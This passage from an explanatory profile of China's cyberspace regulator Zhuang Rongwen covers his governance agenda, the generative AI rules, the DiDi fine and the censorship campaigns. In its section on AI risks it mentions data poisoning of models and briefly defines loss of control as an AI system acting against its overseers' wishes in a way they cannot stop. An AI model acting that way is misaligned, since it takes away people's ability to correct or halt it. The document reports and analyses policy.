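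In the passage that matters most for regulation, which has no quotation marks, Zhuang writes that governance used to cover mainly information and now extends to data, algorithms, large models (the systems behind chatbots) and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The method is also changing, from managing mostly content to managing content, conduct and actors together.

Suppose someone posts a fake video of a bank collapsing. Under the older approach, officials would tell the platform to delete it. The wider approach would also cover the person who keeps posting such videos, the agency that manages the account, the model that generated the pictures and the algorithm that recommended the video.

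Zhuang describes this as a shift already under way, and much of it was, since the CAC had rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The legislation he promises is more conventional, consisting of a basic law against online abuse and a revision of the general rules for internet information services.

Much of the 2018 programme survives eight years later. Zhuang still puts Party leadership first and still calls platforms the "first gate", though he complains that some of them put traffic before responsibility. He still wants ordinary users to help, mainly by reporting bad content, but no longer calls this a people's war. He gives far more space than before to law, the protection of children and victims of online abuse. He keeps the 2018 essay's language about telling China's story well, but also uses a harsher phrase, saying that China should respond to "cognitive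 warfare" from abroad.

Even the parts outside quotation marks may not be Zhuang's own words. Several phrases about propaganda repeat the 2025 interview almost word for word. The article's plan to guard the "entrances" to the internet, to major sources of traffic and to new kinds of service seems to be standard agency language. It had already appeared in the CAC's account of a national conference in June 2026, where Zhuang spoke, as did executives from Douyin, Xiaohongshu and Weibo. The account attributes the plan to the meeting, not to him.

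### Which AI risks has Zhuang named?

The 2018 essay did not mention artificial intelligence, but by 2023 the subject had become hard for him to avoid. Jiang's *China’s cyberspace chief raises concerns over the power of generative AI* reports a speech in Qufu in which Zhuang said the technology could affect every part of society. He was particularly worried about the data companies use, privacy, and the "black box" nature of language models, whose workings even their developers cannot fully inspect. He wanted AI to be "reliable and controllable".

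To other audiences, Zhuang has presented AI as an opportunity. *Internet media called on to swiftly adapt to digitalization trends* (Zhang, 2025) reports that in March 2025 he urged internet media to use AI for more personalised and interactive communication. In November 2025, China Daily's *Xi champions shared future in cyberspace* (2025) quoted him, as chairman of the World Internet Conference, on Xi's proposal for global internet governance.

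His most detailed list of risks is in the 2026 article, where he connects them with three technologies.

| Technology | Problems named in the article |
|---|---|
| Large models | Deepfakes, false information and "data poisoning", which means corrupting the material a model learns from |
| AI agents | Exploitation by the online criminal economy, as agents move towards making decisions themselves |
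| Algorithms | Information cocoons, compulsive use and bias |

In the article, Zhuang also mentions humanlike services and virtual "digital humans", but only as examples of new applications that regulators have to deal with. He does not say what harm they might do.

Zhuang mentions loss of control in one phrase, writing that new technology has made three kinds of risk more prominent: inaccurate information, ethical failures and 技术失控, "technology out of control". AI researchers generally use "loss of control" to mean that a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Zhuang's examples don't go that far, because an agent exploited by criminals is still under human control.

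The article also calls for new technology to be "safe and controllable", which is close to his wording in Qufu. "Controllable" could mean that operators can control their systems or that the state can control the operators, and Zhuang doesn't explain which. At most, the article shows that loss of control is now part of the CAC's official vocabulary. The measures he proposes (registration, assessment, monitoring and graded supervision) might help address it, but he presents them as a response to all the risks together.

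Zhuang also wants to use AI to detect banned material that people spread covertly. This is close to the research centre CSET's reading of Xi. In its introduction to *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance*, a translation of the official summary of Xi's 2025 speech, CSET concluded that Xi seemed to see AI more as a help to party control of the internet than as a threat to it.

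### The fine on DiDi

The CAC ended its year-long review of DiDi on 21 July 2022 with a fine of 8.026 billion yuan, about US$1.2 billion. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, one million yuan each. According to DW's *China fines Didi $1.2 billion* (2022), the regulator said DiDi had illegally collected users' information over seven years and had endangered national security.

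The DiDi case began under review rules that focused on the purchase and installation of network products, as DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) explained, but ended with a penalty for breaking laws on data and personal information. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) mentions reports that the review began because DiDi had ignored official warnings to delay its New York listing. If those reports are right, the data abuses may have been real but not the reason the investigation started.

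Zhuang's personal role in the case is hard to identify. The official who took journalists' questions about the fine was identified only as the "relevant person responsible". Zhuang headed the agency throughout, so he shares responsibility for how it handled the case, and he probably approved a fine of that size. But the Commission, then under Xi, had the final say in cybersecurity reviews, and several other agencies were disciplining technology companies in the same period. It is not known whether Zhuang pressed for the punishment, argued against it or simply carried it out.

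### The generative AI rules

In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for services such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video. The final version came out on 10 July and took effect on 15 August. TIME's *Zhuang Rongwen* (2024), a profile for the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, credited him with "making history" and said the rules required developers to get government approval before releasing a model to the public.

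The April draft would have required every provider to have a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Article 17 of the final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and the provider must also file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The rules cover only services to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company that builds a model to sort its own invoices. A chatbot that discusses the news with anyone who signs up would almost certainly need the assessment.

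In practice, requiring an assessment may differ little from requiring approval. Jiang reported in 2023 that all generative AI products had to pass the CAC's testing and review before public release, and that the regulator had registered 41 algorithms but had not yet licensed any products. TIME's description therefore fits how officials applied the system better than it fits the wording of Article 17.

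The final rules were milder than the draft in other ways. They dropped the requirement that providers make users register under their real names, removed a specific fine of up to 100,000 yuan, and softened the provisions on training data. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies also signed the final version, including the science and industry ministries and the state planning agency. These bodies have more reason than a content regulator to want a strong AI industry, and they may have pushed for the changes. Public comments, which the CAC had requested, may also have played a part.

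All this makes it difficult to treat the rules as Zhuang's personal work. He spoke publicly about their subject, and the final text has separate provisions on two of the concerns he raised in Qufu, data and privacy. These links to him personally are stronger than any in the DiDi case, but they don't show that he wrote any of those provisions, or whether he preferred the strict draft or the milder final version.

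TIME described Zhuang as facing the "seemingly impossible task" of censoring unpredictable technology without stifling innovation. It counted more than 40 approved language models in September 2024. Zhuang's 2026 article reports more than 1,300 registered generative AI services, with over five billion registered users. China has about 1.1 billion people online, so the user total must count people once for each service they join. Registration has evidently not stopped companies from launching products. The totals don't include applications that failed, or products that nobody tried to launch because of the rules, so it remains unclear how much the rules have held back innovation.

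### The removal campaigns

According to Zhuang, between 2021 and 2025 the CAC ran more than 60 campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"), removed 828 million items of "illegal and harmful" information and took action against 170 million accounts.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with those Zhuang gave People's Daily a year earlier, when he said the campaigns had removed 814 million items and dealt with nearly 170 million accounts from 2021 to 2024. Together, the two statements imply that only 14 million items were removed in 2025, compared with an average of more than 200 million a year over the previous four years. The CAC may have changed what it counted, or the later total may not cover all of 2025. These explanations are more likely than a real drop of that size, though platforms may have been blocking more material before anyone could see it. Zhuang doesn't explain the difference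 in the article, and neither total is a reliable measure of how much censorship grew or shrank under him.

The totals also combine very different kinds of content. The campaigns targeted online abuse, content that could harm children, the excesses of celebrity fan groups and malicious rumours about companies, but also the "incitement" of hostile emotions, which can cover much ordinary argument. A fake investment scheme and an angry post about a local government could each count as one item.

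*PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026), a blog post introducing an English translation of the article, describes this as the work of "net censors" serving the party's ideological security. It also refers readers to an earlier post about Ruan Xiaohuan, a blogger on freedom of information whom it describes as persecuted. Zhuang defends this work by arguing that a healthy internet is a public good. He says citizens want protection from fraud, rumours and abuse, and that a foul online environment damages social morals and the country's development.

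The defence is reasonable for fraud and child protection, which governments elsewhere also regulate, but it doesn't answer the objection about politics. In 2018 Zhuang listed attacks on the party's line among the things to control, and in 2026 he quoted Xi describing the internet as a test of the party's hold on power. It is impossible to work out from a single total how much of the 828 million was political.

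Credit or blame for the campaigns belongs more to the institution than to its director. Their name predates Zhuang's tenure, as the 2017 party congress called for a "clear and bright" cyberspace a year before he took over. Platforms and local offices do most of the deleting. But Zhuang shares responsibility for the campaigns, because he has run the CAC through all five years of them and has described their results in print as achievements.

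### Zhuang's standing in late 2026

The party congress of October 2022 elected Zhuang to the Central Committee, the body of about 200 full members from which the top leadership comes. He turned 65 in February 2026. Chinese ministers normally retire at about that age, though the party can keep them on longer.

On 5 November that year, Zhuang addressed a national video meeting of internet officials, held to prepare lectures on the Central Committee's latest decision, which concerned party discipline. Five days later he gave the first lecture himself, to about 300 officials in the northern city of Shijiazhuang. His *Qiushi* article appeared on 1 December.

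The next party congress, due in 2027, will choose a new Central Committee and would be a natural time to replace Zhuang, who will be 66. But in 2016 and 2018 the party changed the CAC's director between congresses, each time promoting a serving or recent deputy director. The CAC's deputy directors in 2026 included Niu Yibing, who chaired the June conference, and Li Changxi and Zhang Yongjun, who attended the November video meeting.
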